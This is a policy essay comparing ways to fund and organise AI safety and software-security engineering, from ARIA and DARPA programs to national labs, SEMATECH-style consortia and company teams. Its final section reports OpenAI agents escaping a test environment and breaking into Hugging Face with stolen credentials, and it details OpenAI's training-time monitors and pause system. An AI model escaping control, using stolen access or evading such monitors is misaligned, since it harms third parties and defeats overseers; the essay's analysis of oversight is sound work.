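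- **Human–AI interaction.** These tools would help people judge whether a specification is right, by showing them hidden assumptions and unusual cases.
- **Sociotechnical integration.** These teams study who should decide how much risk is acceptable, and how a regulator could know that a proof describes the system actually in use.

The other technical area is still applications. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Their connections used to run over dedicated wires but now use the internet. Ammann wants to move on to physical systems such as medical devices and transport as the tools improve.

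ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 theory projects. Most of their leaders work at universities, including Oxford, York, Birmingham, Pisa and Tallinn, but a few are independent researchers. Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford, for example, works on certifying AI agents. At least seven of the projects have closed. Another six teams, with backgrounds ranging from economics and law to philosophy, work on sociotechnical integration. One of the application teams, a start-up called HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of their work, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all its money for tooling but still had some for applications. The program is due to finish at the end of 2027.

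The canceled competition is good evidence that DARPA-style programs are flexible. An FRO founded to train the specialized models would have had to dismiss its staff or find them other work, and its founders would have had a strong incentive to argue that the work was still necessary. Dalrymple had no team to protect. But the timing also helped, because if the models had improved six months later, ARIA might already have signed a contract for the £18 million.

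It is also evidence of a bad bet, because events overtook the original thesis on both the technology and the politics in less than two years. ARIA saved the money, but the machine-learning plan took up about 17 of the program's 42 months. Some of the theory may suit the new aim poorly, since verifying a firewall takes little of the mathematics that Dalrymple wanted for power grids, and the program has little time left to reach the physical systems that would need it. The new tools must also compete with Lean, which general-purpose models can already use.

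Even so, the mistaken plan took up 17 months and almost none of its £18 million, so the loss was fairly small. An agency that could not cancel the plan would have spent the money. Whether the new plan is any better depends on the demonstrations, and Ammann's own minimum standard is credible results on important systems before the program ends.

### TRACTOR

DARPA's TRACTOR program is closer to the Great Refactor, since it too aims to translate C into Rust automatically. DARPA wants the translated code to be as good as what a skilled Rust programmer would write. When it announced the program, it also promised public competitions to test the translators during the program.

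The University of Wisconsin–Madison leads one team, with Berkeley, Edinburgh and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Their $5 million award would pay for about 11 person-years at the Great Refactor's budgeted cost per person, though academic staff are cheaper.

C programmers often move through memory in ways that Rust's compiler forbids, so a line-by-line translation tends to need many "unsafe" blocks, which defeats much of the purpose. The team tries to avoid this with a method called verified lifting. They first work out what a piece of C code computes, such as that a loop full of memory addresses just adds up a list of numbers. They then prove that this summary matches the C code and write Rust code from the summary. The team uses both language models and mathematical analysis, and works on one component at a time because proving a whole program is too hard.

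An exact Rust copy of a C program would reproduce any memory bugs in the original. Sanjit Seshia, one of the Berkeley researchers, says that the Rust version must keep the original's core functionality and also have the desired security properties. The team is therefore building mathematical models of both languages.

The award announcement contains plans but no results. In it, Alvin Cheung, also at Berkeley, says the group has used verified lifting in several other areas but that translating C to Rust is "still a complex and unsolved problem". This conflicts with Bradley and Sastry's expectation that the Great Refactor would need little basic research. Both views could be partly right, since ordinary AI models may translate most code well enough while proofs remain difficult.

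TRACTOR runs the same risk as ARIA's machine-learning plan, because DARPA designed it in 2024 and general-purpose models have become much better at programming since then. The proofs are likely to stay useful longer than the translation, because users will still need a reason to trust the Rust that better models produce.

Even if the program succeeded completely, most of the Great Refactor would remain undone, because the performers' job is to build translators. Somebody else would have to translate the libraries, persuade people to switch and fix whatever broke. A funder could sensibly use a DARPA-style program to find the best translator and an FRO to apply it.

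### Integration, and what is left afterward

Several teams working under separate contracts may not produce parts that fit together. ARIA wants its theory teams to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of their languages, which will be hard for 18 or more projects whose leaders have their own notation and their own papers to write. Ammann proposes to build on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine, and to fund work on a shared platform. DARPA's HACMS program offers some precedent, since it put verified components into a working helicopter. Software libraries are mostly separate products, so different teams can translate them without much coordination. A secure data center is much harder to divide because one weak connection between parts can make the whole facility insecure.

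Much also depends on the manager. The National Academies committee considered program directors central to ARPA-E's success, but found that the agency had drifted toward hiring late-career people and those from national laboratories. A large majority of its directors had never worked at a start-up. A new manager can change the aims while performers are still working to the old ones. Safeguarded AI had an easy succession because Ammann already knew the program, but an agency cannot count on having such a successor. The usual defense of relying on a single manager is that one person can make decisions that a committee would delay or weaken, and ARIA's quick cancellation supports this.

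When the contracts end, the performers go back to their other work. In a university team, the professors stay, but the students who wrote most of the code soon leave. Defenders can reply that the knowledge spreads with them, and the crowding-in around ARPA-E's projects suggests that it does. That reply works well if the goal was to prove that something is possible, but less well if thousands of people now depend on the code, because knowing how it works does not oblige anyone to answer their bug reports.

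ARPA-E has tried to address part of this problem through SCALEUP, which gives more money to companies that have already had an award. The program gets roughly $40 million a year, and the committee wants Congress to raise that to $120 million because few others fund energy companies at that stage. ARPA-E may have incomplete information about what happens after an award. The Energy Department's Inspector General found that the agency had skipped some required site visits and had not checked what awardees reported about the use of their inventions. The audit was about a rule on manufacturing in the United States, but the same information would help show which technologies people adopted.

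Defenders of ARPA-E say its job was never to carry a product to market. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* responds to the 2020 study by calling for other government programs and market incentives to finish the work. That is reasonable for batteries, which companies can eventually sell. E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* reports that private equity investors have put $15.2 billion into companies that ARPA-E backed.

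A free Rust library or proof tool will not attract that kind of money. Its program manager would need to find a foundation, government body or large user to maintain it, preferably before choosing the performers, so that the maintainer has some say in how the performers write the code. ARIA has required the tooling teams to release their work under open licenses by default, which at least makes a handover legally simple. But in May 2026, with 19 months left, Ammann still listed the toolkit's maintenance, documentation and governance among the program's open questions.

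## The case for national laboratories and state institutes

A government laboratory can keep engineers on a piece of software long after an FRO would have closed or a DARPA contract ended. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California has written programs to simulate nuclear weapons since the 1950s, and its staff still adapt them to each new generation of computers. Governments also have classified information, supercomputers and legal powers that a nonprofit cannot buy. But they hire slowly, pay badly and change priorities after elections. How much these problems hurt a project depends partly on who formally employs the staff.

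### Contractor-run laboratories, FFRDCs and ministries

The US Energy Department has 17 national laboratories. At 16 of them the government owns the site and pays a contractor, often a university or a group of companies, to run it. The scientists work for the contractor, so civil service pay scales and hiring rules do not apply to them.

All 16 are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a category that includes institutions without large facilities. One example is the Software Engineering Institute, which Carnegie Mellon University runs for the Defense Department. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the institute has roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year.

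To create an FFRDC, an agency must show that no existing organization meets its need and that its officials know enough to judge the work. It then chooses an operator and signs an agreement for up to five years, which it can renew after a review. A single term is no longer than an FRO's funding, but agencies usually renew. Caltech, for example, has run the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) for NASA since 1958. An FFRDC's staff may see government secrets and companies' confidential data that ordinary contractors cannot, and in return the operator must not use that access to compete with private firms.

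The agency is supposed to set the goals and let the laboratory decide how to reach them. After the National Academies recommended a mission to bring back samples from Mars, NASA decided on a new rover and told JPL to build and operate it. The Energy Department has found it harder to let its laboratories choose their methods. It tightened oversight after complaints about how it managed the laboratories, and then faced complaints about micromanagement.

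A ministry can run an institute without an outside operator. The institute's staff are then government employees who can brief a minister the same day, and the minister can redirect them just as quickly. Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both began this way.

### Secrets, weights and legal powers

An evaluator testing whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon has to know which of its answers are right, and that knowledge is secret. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for this since 2024. The agency and Anthropic also built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and in 2025 they reported 96% accuracy in early tests. An FRO could not have done this work unless the government gave it access to both the experts and the secret information.

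The need to protect model weights is a less conclusive argument for a state laboratory. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. But a government can help by sharing intelligence or vetting staff, without building a laboratory.

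The government also has legal authority, which it may or may not use on a laboratory's behalf. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the US executive compel companies to accept contracts that national defense requires, although people disagree about how far this power could reach into AI development. CAISI has relied on voluntary agreements with companies for access to their models.

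These advantages matter little for the Great Refactor, because the code is public and a government laboratory would have no better access to it than anyone else. The only advantage left is permanence, which also has limits. JPL's rover has been collecting Martian rocks since 2021, but in January 2026 Congress declined to fund NASA's existing plan for bringing them to Earth. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that overall federal science funding is due to fall in 2027.

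### The Exascale Computing Project

The best evidence that national laboratories can build a lot of software together is the Exascale Computing Project, which the Energy Department ran from 2016 to 2024. It cost $1.8 billion, about 18 times the Great Refactor's budget. The department was buying supercomputers that could do a billion billion calculations a second. They would get most of their speed from graphics processors, and much of the laboratories' scientific software ran poorly on those or not at all. The project had to get the software ready in time. (The machines themselves came out of other budgets.)

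Six laboratories led the work, and about 1,000 people worked in roughly 80 teams, some at universities and companies. About two dozen teams wrote applications, such as simulations of wind farms, nuclear reactors and particle accelerators. Others worked on some 70 shared tools that the applications needed, including mathematical libraries and compilers. The project also paid hardware companies to develop parts for the new machines.

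The department managed the project under its rules for building large facilities, so the project's leaders had to commit to a total cost, an end date and measurable targets. Eleven applications were supposed to do 50 times as much work as they had on the department's older machines, although formally only half had to succeed. The leaders fixed these goals years ahead but planned the detailed tasks about a year at a time. Marblestone and colleagues arrived at a similar approach after their trouble with DARPA-style milestones.

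The rule for the shared tools is worth copying. A team met its target only when somebody else used its product, for example in an application or at a computing center. This gave the teams a reason to care about outside users, which academic credit rarely does. The teams also packaged the tools in one collection and tested them together, so the project dealt with the integration problem that ARIA's theory teams still face.

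In 2022, the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory officially became the first machine to reach exascale speed. The project met its formal targets and closed two years later. One application, which simulates particle accelerators, ran about 500 times faster than its predecessor had at the start of the project. A second machine, Aurora, arrived years late, so teams had to write code for hardware they could not fully test.

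When the money for the tools ran out, the engineers kept their jobs, but national laboratory staff charge their hours to funded projects and can't spend long on a software library that nobody is paying for. The department had begun funding small groups to maintain the software in 2023, and these later formed a consortium. In 2024 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, set up a foundation that took in some of the most popular tools. The laboratories kept the people who understood the code, whom an FRO would have lost, but they still needed to find someone to pay for maintenance.

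The department was also its own main customer, an advantage that a security project might lack. Its expensive machines would have been nearly useless without the software, whereas the laboratories would have less reason to persuade a router manufacturer to adopt a Rust library.

### Proposals for new institutions

The proposals for AI differ enormously in size.

| Proposal | What it would provide | Staff | Cost |
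|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Laboratory, small version | A prototype FFRDC for evaluating models | Dozens | A few tens of millions of dollars a year |
| National AI Laboratory, full version | Evaluation, basic research, standards and advice on export controls | About 700, if it matched the Software Engineering Institute | About $130 million a year on the same basis |
| "CAISI+" | Secure computing, emergency assessments and safety research | 80–150 technical staff | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up |
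| House bill on CAISI | A legal basis for the existing center | A cap on technical experts | $20 million a year |
| "Manhattan Project for AI safety" | Isolated government data centers for training and testing risky models | Not stated | Several billion dollars |

The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed that companies train their riskiest models only in data centers that the Energy Department oversees. Government researchers would also train models that companies could not yet afford to train, to see what went wrong. Since then, companies have committed trillions of dollars to computing, so a few billion would no longer put the government ahead of them.

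The National AI Laboratory would be an FFRDC under the Commerce Department. An FFRDC would have an advantage in assessing frontier models, because companies could show it their weights knowing that its operator may not use them to compete. But the Federation of American Scientists also wants the laboratory to support American AI exports. It would then be testing products it was helping to sell, and a foreign buyer could reasonably doubt a favorable result.

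*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes enlarging the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into CAISI+. The main engineering project would be a computing cluster that could hold both companies' model weights and nuclear secrets. The cluster might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its 2024 models, but it would have to withstand attacks from the most capable states. Construction would begin 12 to 18 months into the plan. Less sensitive tests could run on the Energy Department's computers. A fellow on a six-month, part-time program wrote the proposal when CAISI's budget was $10 million a year, so its cost estimates are best read as rough guesses.

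In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032, less than a third of the low estimate for CAISI+. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on technical experts.

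Other people want an international laboratory modeled on CERN, the European particle physics center. Twelve countries signed its founding treaty in 1953 to share machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, says the proposed AI versions would involve billions of dollars in shared infrastructure. That could make sense for a large computing center, but hardly for rewriting libraries, which one country could easily pay for alone. CERN's treaty also rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Members could not run a center for frontier weights or unpatched vulnerabilities on those terms, but dropping the terms would make it much harder for countries to trust each other.

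### The UK AI Security Institute as a builder

AISI has built infrastructure that other people use. Its evaluation toolkit, Inspect, divides a test into three parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model attempts them, and a "scorer" that grades the result. In a hacking test, the dataset might include the task of finding a password hidden on a practice server. The solver lets the model type commands inside a sealed-off computer, and the scorer checks whether the model found the password. Because the parts are separate, a researcher can try a new model or give a model better tools without rewriting the test.

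A ministry had good reasons to pay for the toolkit. AISI needed it for its own evaluations and did not have to earn anything from it, so it could give the code away. But Inspect Evals' shortage of money in 2025 counts against AISI, since a state institute could have paid for the missing maintainers at very little expense.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started with £100 million. It says it has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and priority access to leading models. A government spokesperson told the House of Lords in June 2026 that developers give AISI early access because they respect it, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American center's $10 million at about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million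 for AISI, already within the range proposed for CAISI+.

In 2026 several of AISI's alignment researchers, including the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and at least two members of the alignment team, left to found a nonprofit, Resolution. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gives family reasons for leaving and writes that what bureaucratic friction there was had in many ways decreased as the institute's results earned it more freedom. He was leaving a favorite job and may have been polite about it. Still, permanent funding evidently does not prevent an institute from losing the leaders of a research area all at once.

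AISI had also put much of its alignment money into outside grants, which do not depend on who works at the institute. The Alignment Project, a fund it supports along with other governments, companies and philanthropists, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round.

### Pay, hiring and clearances

New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap on pay for most US government workers, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Researchers who own shares in an AI company may have a conflict of interest if they join the government. Some projects also require security clearances, and a top-secret clearance can take most of a year, but the Federation expects that much of the National AI Laboratory's work would not require clearances.

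The pay cap does not apply to an FFRDC's staff because they work for the operator, though an FFRDC would still struggle to match what AI companies offer. Its supporters answer that many industry researchers have sought university jobs despite much lower salaries, because they want to choose and publish their own work. AISI's recruitment supports this argument, since it hired well even though its job advertisements in 2025 offered most technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, far less than the $350,000–$500,000 that Bradley and Sastry budget for an AI engineer.

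But this argument works better for research than for engineering. In Aghion and colleagues' model, people accept lower pay in exchange for freedom over what they work on. A laboratory that attracts staff by promising freedom cannot assign them to check translated code for three years. To get that work done, it would have to rely on their sense of public service or pay them more.

### Changes of government

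The American center shows how bad the political problem can get. The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025. In April 2026 it hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official described Fall's appointment as interim from the outset. The center also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

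By the autumn it had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the White House planned to have three of the center's senior officials report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some critics worried that the White House could soften or suppress findings in deference to the technology industry, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News republished. Others thought the move might bring the center more influence and money.

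Both could happen. For someone deciding whether to build on the center's tools, the silence is more worrying, because outsiders cannot check work they cannot see. The bill in Congress would make the center harder to abolish, but a law that leaves the same officials in charge would not stop them from redirecting it.

Britain's experience has been milder. In February 2025, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Some researchers feared that this focus would crowd out other work, but AISI launched its alignment fund later that year.

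AISI also survived when Andy Burnham's new government broke up its parent, the technology ministry, in July 2026. Computer Weekly reports that AI policy gained a cabinet-level minister and the direct involvement of the Prime Minister's Office. Two months later the government gave AISI's new vice-chair a second job as security adviser to its AI Taskforce, as the title of the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) indicates. These changes probably strengthen AISI for now, but they also tie it more closely to one prime minister.

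An FFRDC would offer some protection, because a minister cannot simply fire a contractor's engineers or move them to another office. But the agency still controls the budget and can decline to renew the agreement, so the operator has reason to avoid embarrassing it. Wallsten would go further and give a new research institution an endowment that its funders could never take back. That is affordable for the 14 scholars Wallsten has in mind, who would cost $12 million a year and need a $300 million endowment if it paid out 4% annually. At that rate, a laboratory with the Software Engineering Institute's $130 million budget would need more than $3 billion.

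## The case for consortia

A consortium needs no endowment as long as its members find the product worth paying for. The members are usually the organizations that will use the product. They split the cost of something none of them wants to own alone and decide together what it has to do. They also have a reason to adopt it because they helped design it.

Adoption is the weak point of the Great Refactor. If Google, Microsoft, Amazon and some router manufacturers paid for the translations together and agreed beforehand to install them, much of that problem would go away. A consortium could also help with weight security. A chip company has little reason to redesign its products for one cautious customer, but it might if all its largest buyers asked for the same thing.

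### Funding, standards and engineering

Some consortia collect money and give it to outsiders. In the SNP Consortium, for example, drug companies and a charity paid academic laboratories to map common genetic differences. Other consortia write standards, which costs little. The members' staff agree on a test or a rating scale, then apply it in their own organizations. A few consortia employ engineers, either permanently or on loan from members. Many combine these roles. The Open Source Security Foundation, for example, funds work and develops standards.

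A consortium that only makes grants or writes standards has no engineers to assign to a job like rewriting OpenSSL. The best-documented consortium with its own engineers is SEMATECH, which the American semiconductor industry founded in 1987.

### SEMATECH

Japanese chip companies gained market share rapidly in the early 1980s, and the US Defense Department worried about relying on foreign suppliers. Fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, joined SEMATECH to improve how they made chips. The government matched their dues with up to $100 million a year through the agency now called DARPA, for a total budget of about $200 million.

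*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes how SEMATECH was run. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. SEMATECH had 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, about 220 of them on loan from members for 6 to 30 months. Several executives said that its technology spread most easily from person to person, so the loans probably helped members adopt the technology as well as providing staff. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and its members kept doing their own research.

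The limits on dues favored large companies. A company with $3 billion in sales paid 0.5% of its sales in dues, while one with $50 million would have paid 2%. Smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year.

At first SEMATECH bought manufacturing equipment and experimented with it, aiming to shrink the lines on a chip from 0.80 to 0.25 microns. Then it began spending more on projects with the companies that made the equipment, going from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million of its $233 million budget by 1991. According to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, chip makers and their suppliers had a long history of friction. SEMATECH got them to agree on performance targets, then signed contracts for equipment that met the targets. A single chip company would have had less reason to pay for this, since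 the supplier could sell the improved machine to that company's rivals.

LSI Logic and Micron left SEMATECH in 1992 and Harris left in 1993, complaining that the consortium had given up developing advanced processes to hand cash to equipment companies. The change may have been good for the industry as a whole but bad for these three companies.

American chip makers recovered, but SEMATECH was not the only cause. The dollar also fell, the United States reached a trade agreement with Japan, and memory chips became less important than microprocessors. Intel paid SEMATECH about $17 million a year and believed that the resulting manufacturing improvements had saved it $200–300 million. *Federal Research* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, concluded that SEMATECH had shown that such an alliance could help an industry, but was uncertain whether anyone could repeat this elsewhere.

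### Did the subsidy buy more research?

Irwin and Klenow compared six SEMATECH members with 65 other companies, using data from 1970 to 1993 and adjusting for each company's age and usual research spending. They estimated that membership reduced a company's spending on research, including its dues, by about 1.4% of sales. This came to about $300 million a year for the members in their sample.

That could be a good result. If 14 companies each plan to spend $1 million testing the same machine, SEMATECH can test it once and share the results with all of them. The companies save $13 million in total and learn just as much. Irwin and Klenow call this the "sharing" hypothesis. Their "commitment" hypothesis is that a consortium gets companies to pay for research that also helps their rivals and that each would otherwise leave to the others. Members should then spend more, by up to 1% of sales.

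Because spending fell, Irwin and Klenow favored the sharing explanation. They argued that sharing does not justify a subsidy, because companies already have an incentive to save money. Their estimate therefore suggests that SEMATECH was efficient but did not need government funding.

Their model shows how little use each member had to get from the work. Suppose the 14 members are the same size and each pays 1% of its sales. With the government's matching money, SEMATECH can spend the equivalent of 28% of one member's sales. If each dollar it spends replaces θ dollars of a member's own research, the member saves 28θ% of its sales and pays 1% in dues, so

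fall in total research spending = (28θ − 1)% of sales.

A fall of 1.4% implies that θ is about 0.086. Every dollar SEMATECH spent would then have been worth less than nine cents to each member, but $1.20 to all 14 together. Without the government's half of the funding, a member would still have saved 1.2% of its sales in return for dues of 1%, so membership would have been barely worthwhile.

These figures depend on the 1.4% estimate, which is shaky. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, reran the analysis on the original data and found that the published tables had swapped two sets of results and that one coefficient was 100 times too large. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors. When Flamm and Wang kept only manufacturers of integrated circuits and gave more weight to large companies, they still found that members' research spending fell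 by about 1.5% of sales. But the results changed a lot when they added companies and years or used other methods. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

They also rejected the argument about the subsidy. Sharing research can make companies spend more. Suppose two companies each need to spend $60 million on preliminary research, then another $60 million on a product worth $100 million. Alone, each would spend $120 million to earn $100 million, so neither starts. If they split the cost of the preliminary research, each spends $90 million and both go ahead. Their total spending rises from nothing to $180 million, even though neither company's research helps the other's product.

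Sharing and commitment can also happen together, and the savings from sharing can then hide the extra spending from commitment. Flamm and Wang cite a dissertation by John Horrigan that found some evidence that companies outside SEMATECH rose in stock market value when the consortium announced technical results. If outsiders benefited, members had less reason to pay for the work themselves, and a subsidy was easier to defend.

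After government funding ended in 1996, the members contributed more than they had before, so they evidently thought SEMATECH was worth its full cost. Their decision is more informative than either set of regressions. The subsidy may still have been needed to get 14 rivals to start the consortium.

### What AI consortia have delivered

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a nonprofit to develop best practices, support research and help its members share information. It has produced a framework for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. With a common scale, companies can assess jailbreaks consistently and deal with the most dangerous ones first. A standards consortium can do this useful work without a large engineering staff.

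The Forum's members have also paid for outside research. With philanthropists including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, they put over $10 million into the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023. After a first set of grants, the fund chose 11 more projects from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It funded Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign to test the cyberattack skills of agents that can use computers.

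These 11 grants totaled a little over $5 million, or about $460,000 each. Each would pay for roughly one person for one year at the Great Refactor's budgeted rate. The whole fund raised about a tenth of what SEMATECH's members paid each year around 1990, before adjusting for inflation.

The nonprofit Meridian Institute managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over and plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. The takeover kept the fund going but put an industry body in charge of grants partly meant to support independent evaluation of its members' models.

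In February 2024, the US Commerce Department started a much larger consortium, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, in which more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations would help develop guidelines for testing models, managing risks and labeling AI-generated content. The department's standards agency, NIST, publishes such guidance under its own name, so it is hard to tell how much the consortium added. A group that large is good for finding mistakes in a draft, but this one was not set up as an engineering team.

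### AI Forge

The newest American attempt is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF developed with CAISI. It began with a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In January 2026 the organizers held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies to agree on problems that matter for national security but have no immediate commercial payoff.

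DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out the resulting 15 research challenges, five in each of three areas:

- **Interpretability** means working out why a model behaves as it does. One challenge is to trace a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals.
- **Control** means keeping a model to what its operators intend. One challenge is to build a sandbox, a sealed environment for an AI agent, that stops secret information from leaking to lower classification levels.
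- **Adversarial robustness** means that a system keeps working properly when someone deliberately attacks it.

DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. On June 1, it issued a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), asking universities to describe their expertise by June 22. The agency expected to fund several projects a year, each lasting up to 12 months and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. Nearly 130 universities responded.

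By August there was a forum with 129 participating institutions. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers it and negotiates the contracts, while a Governing Council chooses the projects. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website that hosts the forum, gives the rules for the first round. Each university could submit one proposal, for up to $1.5 million over 12 months, with computing costs outside the main budget. The lead researcher had to spend at least 20% of their time on the project. At that point the forum had no active projects.

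The first round closed by the end of August. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* later listed nine challenges for a second round, with a schedule to follow on October 23. It also added a fourth area, AI assurance, which covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. There appears to be no public list of first-round winners.

It is also unclear how far AI companies have joined in. DARPA describes the forum as a partnership of universities, frontier AI companies and government, but in August its website listed only government bodies and universities as participants. Companies may be helping without being listed. If they aren't helping, AI Forge is closer to an ordinary DARPA program with a committee, and it lacks the main advantage of a consortium, that users help pay for and design the product.

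A year before the request for information, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposed a similar consortium under DARPA and NSF, with more definite terms for companies. They would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, government-funded researchers would work on problems the companies face in deploying AI, and the companies would get early access to the results and full commercial rights to them. The government could use the results for its own purposes.

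AI Forge instead asks teams to release their work under permissive open-source licenses. This suits a public good better, because a hospital that contributed nothing can use the tools. It also gives a company less reason to contribute, since it will get the same tools either way.

### Free riders, slow agreement and antitrust law

Free-riding is the obvious weakness of any consortium that builds public goods. In the models that Flamm and Wang review, a joint venture's output of useful research is lowest when each member decides for itself how much to contribute, and highest when members commit to their contributions together. SEMATECH's fixed dues were close to a joint commitment, while a fund that relies on voluntary gifts, such as the AI Safety Fund, is closer to letting each member decide for itself.

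SEMATECH also tried to reward its members with exclusive access. Equipment makers who developed a product with its help had to wait a year before selling it to nonmembers. Outsiders and the equipment makers protested, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991. A security project could hardly use such a rule, because outsiders would stay exposed for that year. Its organizers would need matching public money, or a few members that need the product enough to pay even if others don't, as Amazon did with Lean.

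Rivals also take time to agree. Flamm and Wang write that SEMATECH's focus "zigged and zagged" in its first few years, and it adopted a new long-range plan only in 1992, after appointing a new chief executive. That was five years after SEMATECH was founded, which would be a very long time in AI. But its members had to give two years' notice before leaving, so a dispute about direction did not immediately cut off funding. Consortia can also decide faster by keeping membership small or giving a director the final say, as DARPA does with program managers, although companies may be less willing to pay for a plan they don't control.

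Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, but in 1984 Congress gave registered research consortia a partial exemption. SEMATECH also stayed out of its members' markets and left them free to compete in research. Companies that jointly rewrite a library or build an evaluation toolkit could follow the same pattern. An agreement to delay the release of new models until they pass a safety test would be legally riskier, because it would limit what the companies sell.

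### Many small grants

For engineering-heavy projects, the bigger danger is that a consortium will divide its money among many teams when it needs one system. A committee of equals can more easily agree on 11 grants than on one engineering staff, and small grants let every member get its favorite topic funded. AI Forge's $1.5 million limit would pay for about three person-years at the Great Refactor's rate. With that, a university team could produce a promising sandbox for AI agents, but probably not one that an agency could rely on for years. AI Forge also excludes national laboratories and FFRDCs, even as subcontractors, so their permanent engineers cannot help finish the work.

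The organizers could reply that AI Forge is meant for foundational research, where it makes sense to try many ideas. Kraprayoon's plan accounts for this difference by using focused research organizations for work with clear technical milestones, such as securing the large computing clusters that train AI models.

SEMATECH's later work suggests another solution when a consortium's members will buy a product rather than build it. AI companies that wanted tamper-resistant chips could agree on one specification, pay a central staff to test prototypes against it, and contract with chip makers for the hardware. They would also need to promise to buy the chips that passed.

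## The case for teams inside AI companies, and for independence from them

A team inside an AI company can have its safeguards put into use at once, without waiting for anyone to buy or install them, because its employer owns the models. It can also study models that nobody outside has seen. But management decides what the team works on, how much computing power it gets and what it may tell outsiders. In June 2026, a group of researchers in alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) founded the nonprofit Resolution partly to avoid those conditions.

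### Monitoring models during training

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes AI companies as uniquely placed to do research that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power. Access matters more now that companies withhold some models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI withheld several in 2026, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Researchers limited to released models would have been studying older ones.

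Some safeguards also have to work during training, before outsiders have anything to test. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. At the time OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run in which models could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system its staff built over the following weeks.

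Each time a model writes a token, which is a word or piece of a word, small detectors check the activity inside the model for signs of trouble. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. These search the model's reasoning and actions for data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

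They now have a second system for pausing it, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes. Control Room connects to every job in which OpenAI's researchers run a model, and it stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. But under the August rules, the decision itself could take an hour. By November, OpenAI had made the pause automatic in at least one case, when a frontier research model reaches the internet.

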